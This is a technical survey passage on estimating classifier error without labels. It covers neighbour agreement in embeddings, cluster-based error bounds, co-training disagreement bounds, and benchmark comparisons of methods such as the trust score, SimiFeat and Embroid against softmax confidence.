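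Balcan and colleagues also have a tester that doesn't need predefined clusters. It tests whether inputs of opposite classes are always at least a distance γ apart, which is closer to what a neighbour check relies on. It divides the space into small regions, treats each one as a cluster, and also compares labels across nearby regions. It too needs few labels, but its guarantee requires on the order of 1/(γ²ᵈε²) *unlabelled* inputs, where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε is the smallest violation worth detecting. For γ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the first factor alone is 10²⁰. Tan and Zang cite an estimate of 10 to 20 intrinsic dimensions for a large collection of face images, so ten is not a pessimistic choice. Fixing some clusters and estimating δ for those is therefore a better option for a project.

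### A lower bound on the error

Let error(*f*) be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Then

error(*f*) ≥ *d*(*f*) − δ

To see why, imagine repairing the predictions until every cluster is uniform. First change each wrong prediction to the true class, which changes a share error(*f*) of them. The predictions now equal the true labels. Then change the minority in each cluster to the majority class, which changes a further share δ. Every cluster is now uniform, after changes to at most error(*f*) + δ of the predictions. But *d*(*f*) is the smallest share that can achieve this, so *d*(*f*) ≤ error(*f*) + δ. (The same argument works with more than two classes if "minority" means everything outside the cluster's largest class.)

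Suppose that *d*(*f*) is 12% on a new camera-trap collection, and that δ, bounded using labelled pairs, is at most 6.4%. The classifier then gets at least 5.6% of the collection wrong. If its developers had published an error rate of 2%, the project would know that this figure doesn't hold for its own photographs. The project would need only its existing predictions and a few hundred labels to find this out, and it could use the same labels equally well to check a second classifier on the same clusters.

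The bound is useful only when *d*(*f*) is larger than δ. A perfect classifier has *d*(*f*) = δ, because its predictions are the true labels.

The bound is valid for any clustering, as long as *d*(*f*) and δ refer to the same one. Splitting clusters into smaller ones can only lower both quantities, and if every photograph is its own cluster, both are zero and the bound is uninformative.

Neighbour agreement gives a rough estimate of *d*(*f*) without clustering. If an input's neighbours behave like random members of its cluster, then one minus the average agreement lies between *d*(*f*) and 2*d*(*f*), for the same reason as with labelled pairs. An average agreement of 0.92 would put *d*(*f*) between 4% and 8%. Real neighbours are closer to the input than random cluster members are, so they may agree with it more often, which would make the estimate too low.

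### Why there is no upper bound

Suppose 1,000 photographs form two equal clusters, the first containing only baboons and the second only vervet monkeys, so δ = 0. The classifier's prediction differs from the cluster's majority prediction for 40 photographs in the first cluster and 20 in the second, so *d*(*f*) is 6%. A check flags those 60 photographs.

If the majority prediction is right in both clusters, the 60 flagged predictions are exactly the errors, and the error rate is 6%. Flipping every prediction in the second cluster leaves the same 20 photographs in the minority, so *d*(*f*) is still 6% and the check flags the same 60 photographs. But the classifier now labels 480 of the 500 vervet monkeys as baboons, and its error rate is 52%.

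| Clusters with the right majority prediction | Error rate | Errors among the 60 flags | Errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6% | 60 | 0 |
| Baboons only | 52% | 40 | 480 |
| Vervet monkeys only | 48% | 20 | 460 |
| Neither | 94% | 0 | 940 |

In the second row, all 20 flags in the vervet cluster fall on correct predictions. The classifier got no other vervet monkeys right, so changing these predictions to match their neighbours would raise the error rate there to 100%.

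The lower bound is true in all four rows, since 6% is never more than the error rate. For an upper bound, one has to assume that the majority prediction in each cluster is the cluster's majority class. Then making the predictions uniform changes a share *d*(*f*) of them, and the uniform predictions are wrong only for a share δ of inputs. Hence

error(*f*) ≤ *d*(*f*) + δ

This extra assumption is plausible for a classifier that is right 95% of the time and whose errors are scattered. It fails when the errors are consistent, which can easily happen when a classifier is moved to a new site.

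Labels are an efficient remedy if the clusters are pure. One label per cluster is enough to tell which prediction is right for all of it, so two labels would identify the correct row of the table. Random labels are less efficient, because some clusters get several and others get none. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, give the relevant formula for groups of inputs that must share a class. If group *j* contains a share *P*ⱼ of the inputs, then after *m* random labels the chance that the next input belongs to a group with no label is

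Σⱼ *P*ⱼ(1 − *P*ⱼ)ᵐ

With 100 equal groups and 400 random labels, this is about 1.8%. In mixed clusters, a single label may come from the minority class. Rigollet shows that if clusters are also not almost evenly split between classes, the error within clusters of a majority vote among each cluster's labels approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast as labels accumulate. A neighbour check can use a labelled reference pool in much the same way, and guarantees such as the one for the trust score, which is based on distances to labelled inputs, rely on such a pool.

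### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

The table is a case of a more general limit. The photographs in any pool, their embeddings and the classifier's predictions would be the same whether all the predictions were right or all were wrong, so any score computed from them would be the same too. Without some assumption that links inputs to classes, no label-free check can distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 100%.

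Mey and Loog describe a probabilistic version due to Seeger. In this model, one set of parameters determines which inputs occur, another determines the class of an input, and the two sets are independent. Any finite number of unlabelled inputs therefore leaves what one should believe about the second set unchanged. Adding a fixed classifier's predictions makes no difference, because the classifier computes them from the same inputs. Its training labels do contain information about classes, but running it on more unlabelled inputs adds none.

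A clean geometric structure is not enough to escape the limit. Mey and Loog report that, in regression (predicting a number instead of a class), knowing the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie brings essentially no advantage unless one also assumes that the output changes slowly along the surface. For a neighbour check, this means that well-separated clusters in an embedding are not by themselves evidence that the clusters correspond to species, since they could correspond to cameras instead.

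The cluster assumption rules out many sets of true labels but leaves more than one. With two classes, δ = 0 and *N* clusters, 2ᴺ sets remain possible, because each cluster can belong to either class. The rows of the table show the four possibilities for two clusters. A project that trusts its flags assumes that the classifier is mostly right in every cluster, which rules out all but one of these possibilities.

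### When clusters should correspond to classes

A causal argument predicts where the cluster assumption should hold. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) starts from the principle that the separate mechanisms in a causal process contain no information about one another. If *X* causes *Y*, one mechanism produces *X* and another turns *X* into *Y*. The distribution of *X* should then contain no information about how *Y* depends on *X*, so unlabelled examples of *X* should not improve predictions of *Y*.

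If *Y* causes *X*, one mechanism produces *Y* and another turns *Y* into *X*. The distribution of *X* depends on both, so it can contain information about how to infer *Y* from *X*, and unlabelled examples can help.

Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, list age, diet, smoking and family history as possible causes of a disease, and symptoms and test results as its effects. If a disease changes several blood values at once, patients who have it may form a separate cluster. But a cluster of patients with similar ages and diets probably reflects who lives near the hospital, and the boundary between high and low risk may pass through it. A neighbour check on a classifier that uses only risk factors would therefore have little theoretical support, even if the neighbours agreed.

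Camera traps are on the favourable side, because being a vervet monkey causes an animal to look like one, and its appearance causes the pixels. If a volunteer chose the label after seeing the picture, however, the picture caused the label. As evidence for the argument, Schölkopf cites a later meta-analysis of published semi-supervised learning benchmarks, whose results matched the prediction. The meta-analysis concerned training, so it does not settle whether a classifier's mistakes stand out from their clusters.

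The argument also shows only that clusters *can* be informative in this direction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a simple case in which the cluster assumption makes a classifier worse even though each class is a single bell-shaped cloud of points. If the clouds for two species overlap enough, they form one dense region, and the true boundary runs through it.

Many problems include both causal features, *X*_C, and effect features, *X*_E. For these, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose a conditional cluster assumption, which is that points in the same cluster of *X*_E *given X*_C share a class. For example, a blood marker might rise with age in everybody and be higher at any given age in people with a certain disease. An ill 40-year-old and a healthy 70-year-old might then have the same level. If most patients in the database are either about 40 or about 70, ordinary clustering finds two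 age groups, each containing both ill and healthy people. Clustering the marker levels among people of the same age separates the ill from the healthy.

They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which each class follows its own straight line relating cause to effect. Two standard kinds of semi-supervised method split the data by the causal feature instead of by the line, and misclassify about 50% of the points, no better than guessing. A neighbour check would also fail on such data, because a classifier that made the same split would almost always give neighbouring points the same label, even though half of its labels would be wrong.

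The causal features in this scheme can include some that affect the other measurements but not the class. In camera-trap data, the camera's location and the time of day are partly of this kind, because they change the background and the light whatever the animal is. The conditional assumption is a reason to look for neighbours among photographs from the same camera at a similar hour, so that vegetation and darkness don't determine which photographs count as similar. This restriction makes the pool for each search much smaller and increases the risk that the nearest neighbours are near-copies with the same mistake.

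### What independent votes would add

With several embeddings, each input gets several neighbour votes. Suppose there are two classes and three votes, each wrong for 10% of inputs. If the votes' errors are independent, all three are wrong for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of inputs. If the votes are always wrong on the same inputs, all three are wrong for 10%, so the second and third embeddings add nothing.

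Even partial dependence between votes can make unanimous errors much more common. Suppose each of three votes is wrong on 10% of inputs, and a fifth of those failures are shared, so that all three votes are wrong together on 2% of inputs. If the remaining failures are independent, all three votes are wrong on about 2.05% of inputs, twenty times the rate under full independence. Adding more embeddings would reduce the extra 0.05%, but the total could not fall below the shared 2%.

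To reveal the classifier's errors, the votes have to be independent of the classifier as well as of one another. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5,000 of 100,000 photographs. If the votes are independent of it, all three support the wrong prediction on about five of those photographs, and at least one disagrees on the other 4,995 or so. But if 1,000 of the errors are on photographs so blurred that every vote makes the same mistake as the classifier, at least those 1,000 get unanimous support. Having more than two classes helps somewhat, because a vote for a different wrong class still disagrees with the classifier.

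Neighbours within one embedding are not independent votes in this sense when their labels are the classifier's own predictions. Only measurements can show how often different embeddings fail on the same inputs.

### Disagreement between independent views

Independence also makes the upper bound possible, as research on co-training showed. Blum and Mitchell wanted to classify web pages from a few labelled examples. They described each page with two "views", the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to determine the class. For their main theorem, they also assumed that the two views are independent given the class. Once a page is known to be a course home page, for example, the words on it give no further information about the words in links pointing to it. In co-training, a classifier for each view labels examples for the other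 to learn from.

A simplified calculation for two classes shows what independence adds. Let a first rule be wrong with probability *e*₁ and a second with probability *e*₂, independently, and at the same rates for both classes. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so their disagreement rate is

*u* = *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) = *e*₁ + *e*₂(1 − 2*e*₁)

If *e*₁ is at most 1/2, the last term can't be negative, so *e*₁ ≤ *u*. The disagreement rate, which you can measure without labels, is therefore an upper limit on the first rule's error rate and, by symmetry, on the second's. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and a neighbour vote from an independent view is wrong on 10%, they disagree on 14%. From that disagreement rate alone, you can conclude that the classifier's error rate is at most 14%.

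That conclusion still depends on the classifier being better than chance. Rules with error rates of 95% and 90% also disagree on 14% of inputs. The formula can be rearranged as

1 − 2*u* = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

which shows that a disagreement rate below 50% means that the two rules are either both better than chance or both worse. Unlabelled data can't determine which.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a much more general result. It covers any number of classes, allows for a limited unlabelled sample, and lets a rule give no answer for some inputs. The first rule's error rate on a class is estimated by how often it disagrees with the second rule on the inputs that the second rule puts in that class. This estimate is good if the two rules largely agree and the sample is large. The rules have to agree sufficiently on every class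 separately, so two rules that both put every input in the same class don't qualify, although they never disagree.

The guarantee holds only up to a permutation of the class names. Two rules that both call every baboon a vervet monkey and every vervet monkey a baboon satisfy all the conditions. Dasgupta and colleagues call this "the best we can hope for using unlabeled data alone", and suggest using a smaller amount of labelled data to find the right permutation. Blum and Mitchell found a similar limit. Under their independence assumption, complete knowledge of the unlabelled data still leaves the four candidates in the earlier table: the correct labelling, its reverse, and the two that give every input the same class.

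The bound depends on independence, and the calculation doesn't reveal when that assumption is false. If the classifier and the neighbour vote are both wrong on the same 10% of inputs, they never disagree, and the calculation puts the classifier's error rate at zero. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is at best approximately true in practice, and suggest a future bound that would allow for slight dependence between the views. Blum and Mitchell first call independence somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write a page and the links to it, but then say that their own theorem can be read as showing why it is not so plausible after all. The theorem implies that, under independence, a weak initial guess and enough unlabelled pages would be all anyone needs to learn to classify the pages.

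Schölkopf notes that we would expect two views to be independent given the class if the class were the only cause of both. Two embeddings of one photograph are far from meeting this condition, because both are computed from the same pixels, which are also affected by blur, darkness and an animal standing too close to the lens. A photograph and a sound recording of the same animal would be a better pair, though an animal that is far from the camera is probably far from the microphone as well.

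## Benchmark experiments with one embedding

Researchers test a neighbour check on a dataset whose true classes are known. They hide those classes while the check scores each prediction, then use them to see which predictions were wrong. Most of these checks compare a new input with labelled training examples, so they are "label-free" only in that the deployment inputs have no labels.

### The trust score

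Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that uses distances to labelled examples instead of a count of votes. The method first removes isolated training examples, which may be outliers. For each example, it measures the distance to the tenth-nearest example of the same class, and it discards a fixed share of each class, starting with the largest distances. The user chooses that share by trying several values on the training data. The trust score of a prediction is then

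trust(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance from *x* to the nearest example of the predicted class)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "baboon". If the nearest labelled baboon is 8 units away and the nearest vervet monkey is 4 units away, the trust score is 0.5, which suggests the label may be wrong. If the classifier had predicted "vervet monkey", the score would have been 2. Only the nearest example of each class matters, so a rare class isn't automatically at a disadvantage, as it is when neighbours vote.

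Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough training data, a classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier (the rule that always picks the most probable class) when its trust score is sufficiently low and agrees with it when the score is sufficiently high. The proof assumes that each class lies near a low-dimensional surface, and that an input clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's is more likely to belong to the closer class. The guarantee concerns agreement with the optimal rule, which is wrong 45% of the time where 55% of similar photographs show baboons and 45% show vervet monkeys. The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because one term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks as *n*^(−1/(2*d*)) for *n* examples on a surface of dimension *d*. With *d* = 10, halving that term takes about a million times as many examples.

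The first experiments used a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of five small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. Half of each dataset was the reference pool and the other half was for testing. The predictions that the trust score ranked as most suspicious consistently included a higher share of real errors than those ranked as most suspicious by the classifier's own confidence. But when Jiang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits for longer, the trust score's lead shrank as the network became more accurate.

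Jiang and colleagues then tried four image datasets: MNIST and SVHN, which contain digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 tiny photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They took the embeddings from the last layers of the classifiers. Here the trust score improved little or not at all on confidence, and they call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Perhaps distances within these layers add little because a classifier computes its confidence from the same layers. High accuracy is a less likely explanation, and can't be the whole one, because the CIFAR-100 network was wrong on about 30% of test images. Jiang and colleagues say only that high-dimensional feature spaces were more challenging and that the choice of layer made little difference.

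### Learning how much the neighbours matter

The trust score is a fixed formula that ignores the classifier's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula with a small trained network, NeighborAgg. NeighborAgg finds the *K* nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance *d* into a similarity, exp(−*d*). From these similarities and the classifier's softmax probabilities, it computes a new probability for each class. The score is the new probability of the class the classifier predicted.

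NeighborAgg needs more labels than the trust score does. In addition to labelled training examples, it needs a separate labelled validation set, on which it learns how to weigh the neighbours against the classifier.

Xiong and colleagues also ran the trust score and plain confidence on the same classifiers, so their results compare all three methods. The tabular tasks are recognising printed letters, identifying land cover in satellite data (Landsat), and predicting which credit-card customers will default. For these tasks, they measured distances between examples using the raw features.

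| Dataset | Classifier | Confidence, AUROC | Trust score, AUROC | NeighborAgg, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Landsat | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
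| Card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Card default | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Card default | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Confidence beat the trust score in six of the nine tabular cases. The trust score had its largest advantage with logistic regression on the letters data. Logistic regression can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so the neighbours probably provided information that the classifier couldn't use. With a random forest on the same data, confidence did better.

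On images, the trust score did better than in the original experiments, beating confidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks, so it is hard to tell why.

Neighbours helped least on Card default, which fits the causal argument about when clusters should correspond to classes. A customer's age and finances are more like causes of a default than effects of one, whereas the identity of a letter causes its shape. The pattern was similar on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, where NeighborAgg did better with only the classifier's probabilities than with only the neighbours. Two datasets are weak evidence for a causal theory, but they are a reason to be careful with neighbour checks on data of this kind.

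The full NeighborAgg beat both reduced versions on all seven tabular datasets in that comparison. On Landsat, the weights it learned for the neighbours and for the classifier's probabilities had a correlation of −0.90 across classes, so the network relied on the neighbours mainly for classes where it gave the classifier less weight. Neighbours therefore seem more useful when added to confidence than when they replace it, at least when there are labels to learn how to combine the two.

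### Distance and agreement in language tasks

A prediction can look suspicious because the neighbours are far away or because they have a different label. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, gave each of these its own term in a method called kNN-UE. It multiplies all of the classifier's raw scores by a single number,

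*W* = *A* × (mean of exp(−*d*ᵢ/τ)) + *B* × (*a* + *c*)

where the *d*ᵢ are the distances to the neighbours, *a* is the share of neighbours whose true label matches the prediction, and *A*, *B*, *c* and τ are constants fitted on labelled validation data. A positive *W* leaves the predicted class unchanged, but a small one pulls the softmax probabilities closer together.

The earlier photograph had raw scores of 5 for baboon, 2 for vervet monkey and 0 for impala, which gave a softmax confidence in "baboon" of 0.95. With *A* = *B* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and τ = 1 (the values in the paper's illustration) and three neighbours at a distance of 1, the confidence becomes 0.88 if all three neighbours are baboons and 0.55 if none is.

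Hashimoto and colleagues tested kNN-UE on text. They used 32 neighbours and embeddings from the last layer of DeBERTa, a language model that they had trained for each task. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. When the task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.4 percentage points with softmax to 1.0 with kNN-UE. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gap fell from 8.4 to 1.4.

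A reviewer needs better ranking, which better calibration does not guarantee. The reported AUROC rose only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.6% on the film reviews and from 97.0% to 97.2% on the sentence task. A second ranking measure improved more. It calculates how many more errors remain at each threshold than would remain under a perfect ranking, and this excess fell by about a quarter on both tasks. On sentence pairs from a different source, the excess fell by only 7% and AUROC dropped slightly.

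Hashimoto and colleagues applied the film-review classifier to restaurant reviews and compared kNN-UE with and without the agreement term. As intended, adding the term lowered average confidence more for wrong predictions (from 0.82 to 0.72) than for correct ones (from 0.95 to 0.93). In a task that involved finding names of people and places, however, the excess error was lower without the term. They suggest that very unequal class sizes or a large number of classes may be responsible. Simple neighbour voting also has trouble under these conditions.

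### Wrong labels as a stand-in for wrong predictions

The methods described so far all need a reference pool with true labels. SimiFeat, which Zhu and colleagues developed to find wrong labels in datasets, works with a pool in which any label may be wrong. This is the strictest meaning of label-free, and it applies to a project that has only its classifier's predictions.

Zhu and colleagues describe label noise by the probability that an example receives each possible label, given its true class and features. A classifier's predictions fit this description, because a classifier is a labeller that always gives the same label to the same input. SimiFeat could therefore run on predictions unchanged, but how well it would work depends on the embedding and on how the errors are distributed.

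Their condition on the embedding, (*k*, δₖ) label clusterability, requires each input to have a probability of at least 1 − δₖ of sharing its true class with *all* of its *k* nearest neighbours. Their formula for choosing *k* uses the same δₖ.

The condition is strict, since one mismatched neighbour out of ten breaks it. Using CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, Zhu and colleagues found that only 64% of CIFAR-10 images and 20% of CIFAR-100 images met it. SimiFeat still found wrong labels in both datasets. A majority vote requires far less than unanimity. If neighbours mismatched independently, about 96% of individual neighbours in CIFAR-10 and 85% in CIFAR-100 would have the right class.

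The experiments used labels from crowd workers so that the mistakes would be realistic. About 16% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. SimiFeat repeated its check 21 times with randomly altered copies of the images and flagged a label if most of the repetitions did. With embeddings trained on the same images without labels, its F1 was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100. The best rival method that trained a model on the noisy labels reached 0.65 on both.

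Much of that lead came from the embedding. When every method used CLIP, SimiFeat scored 0.87 on CIFAR-10 against 0.83 for the best rival, and both scored 0.79 on CIFAR-100. The embedding also had to suit the data. On CIFAR-100, an embedding trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave an F1 of 0.68, while a network of the same design trained on the broader ImageNet gave 0.77.

### Why simulated noise is too easy

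Researchers often simulate wrong labels by choosing images at random and giving each a random wrong class. Zhu and colleagues did this to 60% of CIFAR-10, and SimiFeat reached an F1 of 0.96. It can score this high when most labels are wrong because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. Among the neighbours of a cat image, about 40% still have the label "cat" and each other class accounts for less than 7%, so the vote is rarely close.

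A real classifier confuses cats with dogs more often than with aeroplanes. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) imitated this more closely by training a model on the correct labels and using its highest-scoring *wrong* class as the false label for a random 10% of the images. SimiFeat's F1 was 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.97 and 0.88 under 60% random noise.

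The drop is partly an effect of the noise rate. Flagging every single image gives an F1 of 0.75 when 60% of labels are wrong, but only 0.18 when 10% are. Still, three methods that train on the noisy labels all did better than SimiFeat under the same 10% noise, with an F1 of 0.85 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 to 0.62 on CIFAR-100. (They would probably have less to offer for checking a classifier, because a new model trained on its predictions would tend to learn its systematic mistakes.)

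Srikanth and colleagues suspected that SimiFeat owed its success more to CLIP and the altered copies than to the neighbour vote. To test this, they used CLIP to pick the class whose name best matched each image and flagged the labels that differed. They conclude that this did almost as well as SimiFeat. That was true for random noise, where the two methods' F1 scores differed by about 0.01. But with the more realistic false labels, SimiFeat's F1 was 0.17 higher on both datasets, so the vote seems to matter most in the case closest to a classifier's errors.

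Even these false labels are easier to find than real errors, because the images that get them are still chosen at random, so correctly labelled neighbours usually outvote them. When a classifier mislabels a whole group of similar images, as with input C, there is no correctly labelled majority to expose the error. None of the experiments with SimiFeat measured how often real classifiers fail in this way.

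In *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels*, Bozkurt and Ortega (2025) chose neighbours by their positions relative to one another as well as to the input. They also estimated how reliable each label was, relying less on distance as the noise increased. Their method was more accurate than ordinary nearest-neighbour voting on CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. They aimed to classify new images correctly despite noisy training labels, so the result doesn't show how many of a deployed classifier's errors such a vote would flag.

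### Distance without any vote

A check can also work without the neighbours' labels. Embedding Density, which Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) introduced in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, accepts a prediction if enough training images lie within a set distance of the input. It doesn't use the predicted class, so it can't detect that an image classified as "baboon" is surrounded by training images of vervet monkeys.

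Kazanskii and Kasianov tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, using separate models for the embeddings. The test images came from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection made to resemble ImageNet, and from ObjectNet, which is much harder. They used labelled images from ImageNet-V2 to choose the distance and the number of neighbours, so the method is label-free only in a loose sense.

Kazanskii and Kasianov measured how accuracy rises as the check accepts fewer predictions. With DINOv2 embeddings and the DeiT-Base classifier, the check achieved 45% of the largest possible gain on ImageNet-V2. The classifier was right on 70% of all images, and its accuracy on accepted images averaged about 83% over acceptance rates from 10% to 100%. On ObjectNet, where the same classifier was right only 27% of the time, the gain was 21% of the maximum and varied widely between groups of classes. With embeddings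 from MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, the gains were 19% of the maximum on ImageNet-V2 and 4% on ObjectNet. They attribute most of DINOv2's advantage over its predecessor to its larger and more varied training set.

The paper compares Embedding Density with scores computed from a classifier's output on a different task, telling ImageNet images from those in the other two collections, so these gains don't show that distance works better than confidence. On that task, Embedding Density had an AUROC of 0.59 for ImageNet-V2, little better than chance, even though the same kind of distance had usefully separated right from wrong predictions on those images. On ObjectNet its AUROC was 0.85, while the best of the other scores reached 0.90.

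### Where plain confidence wins

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to using benchmarks for unfamiliar inputs to judge a score meant to find a classifier's errors. A score does better on such a benchmark if it flags unfamiliar images that the classifier got right and accepts familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

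One study compared how well scores from several research fields detected actual classifier errors, keeping the network design and training the same as far as possible. The datasets included camera-trap pictures (iWildCam), tissue slides from different hospitals, and CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Softmax confidence was the best score overall. The other methods included ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

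*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested a neighbour score more directly. It compared nine scores, including the trust score and softmax confidence, on six medical datasets, with tasks ranging from sorting microscope images of kidney cells into eight types to detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The classifiers were ResNets, a standard kind of image network, and the trust score used embeddings from their second-to-last layer together with the labelled training set. No score consistently outperformed softmax confidence. The trust score could still do better on a particular dataset, but a hospital with no labelled errors of its own wouldn't know in advance whether its dataset was one of those.

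The two groups disagree about how to measure success. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, because some scores require changes to the classifier that may make it less accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues use AUROC instead, because a more accurate classifier gets a better averaged error rate even if its score is no better at finding errors. Softmax confidence did well on both measures, so its success doesn't seem to depend on this choice.

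*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) extended the comparison to medical images with realistic changes between training and use. Again, no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range, although averaging the softmax outputs with Monte Carlo dropout improved it. Even so, substantial numbers of errors went undetected in three of the four tasks. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes maximum softmax as the best score across a wide range of datasets and networks, but it cites a 2023 result for this and doesn't test neighbour scores itself.

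Overall, these comparisons favour confidence over neighbour agreement when a modern network classifies images of the kind it was trained on and the neighbours come from its own embedding. Confidence also does better on tabular data whose classes overlap heavily, such as card defaults. Neighbour agreement does best when the classifier is too simple for the data, or when labels are available to learn how to combine it with confidence.

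### A trained failure predictor

If a project does have labelled errors, it could also train a model to predict them directly, without using neighbours. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of the class names, and a softmax over the similarities gives its confidence. ViLU trains a small network on labelled examples to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The network's inputs are the image's embedding, the embedding of the predicted class name, and a weighted mixture of all the class-name embeddings.

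On ImageNet, ViLU had an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for confidence. It outperformed confidence on all 13 classification datasets. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate averaged about 30%, compared with 71% for confidence. A version given only the image's embedding scored 0.787 on ImageNet, worse than confidence, and adding the predicted class name raised this to 0.888. So the image alone gave little information about whether the answer was wrong, which is a reason to prefer neighbour scores that use the predicted class over ones that use only distance.

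Lafon and colleagues didn't test a neighbour score, so there is no direct comparison between ViLU and the methods above. ViLU also has much more information than a check without labels, since it trains on examples of CLIP's errors from the dataset in question. It needed only 2.5% of the available ImageNet training data to outperform confidence.

Without that help, most of the advantage disappeared. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on a large collection of captioned web images and applied it to 12 other datasets with no further training. ViLU's average false-positive rate was 68.6%, against 70.5% for confidence. It did better on eight of the datasets and worse on four, including one of car models, where its rate was 84%, against 73% for confidence.

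## Benchmark experiments with several embeddings

A neighbour check in one embedding can miss an error if the misclassified input lies among inputs that share its predicted class. Another embedding may place that input elsewhere, so searching several embeddings gives more chances to detect the error. Researchers have tried collecting a vote in each embedding, comparing the neighbour lists from different embeddings, and checking the predicted class in a second embedding.

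### A vote in each embedding

Embroid, by Guha and colleagues, is closest to the check that uses a pool of unlabelled inputs. It starts with a language model's yes-or-no answers to a question, such as whether a contract clause mentions audits. The only labels are those on the six worked examples in the model's prompt. For each text, Embroid finds the ten nearest neighbours in each of two or three embeddings. The vote in each embedding is "yes" if "yes" answers are more common among those neighbours than in the whole pool.

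It then has to decide how much to trust each vote and the model's own answer. For this it borrows a technique from weak supervision, which combines labels from several unreliable sources. Write the accuracy of source *i* as (1 + *a*ᵢ)/2, so that *a*ᵢ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect source. If the sources make their errors independently given the true class, two of them agree with probability (1 + *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ)/2. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be twice their agreement rate minus one. Three sources then give three equations, whose solution is

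*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

and similarly for the other two. Suppose the model agrees with one neighbour vote on 65% of texts and with another on 62%, and the two neighbour votes agree with each other on 60%. The values of *c* are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, so *a*₁ is 0.6 and the model's estimated accuracy is 80%. The same calculation gives 75% and 70% for the neighbour votes. If the model answers "yes" and both neighbour votes are "no", the odds in favour of "no" are (0.75/0.25) × (0.70/0.30) / (0.80/0.20) = 1.75, a probability of 64%.

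The calculation assumes that all the sources are better than chance and that their errors are independent. Independence is doubtful because Embroid computes the neighbour votes from the model's own answers. Shared mistakes can make the estimated accuracies too high.

Embroid also needs each embedding to be smooth, which is a version of the cluster assumption with a distance in it. If two texts lie within a distance ε of each other, they must share a class with probability at least *M*(ε), which falls as ε grows. A neighbour's answer then matches the true class of the text with a probability *q* of at least the model's accuracy times *M*(ε). With an accuracy of 80% and *M*(ε) = 0.9, *q* is at least 72%. If the neighbours' errors are independent, the chance that a vote among *k* neighbours is right is at least

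1 − exp(−2*k*(*q* − ½)²)

This bound is loose. For *k* = 10 and *q* = 0.7, it guarantees only a 55% chance of a correct majority, whereas the actual chance would be about 85%.

Guha and colleagues tested six language models from 2021 and 2022. They ran four of them on all 95 tasks and the other two on only 12 because of the cost. The table shows average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five of the models. The "simple majority" gives equal weight to the model's answer and each neighbour vote.

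| Model | Original answers | Simple majority | Embroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (12 tasks) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (12 tasks) | 80.6 | 84.4 | 85.5 |
| Bloom | 54.7 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| OPT | 48.2 | 56.1 | 59.8 |
| GPT-JT | 67.8 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
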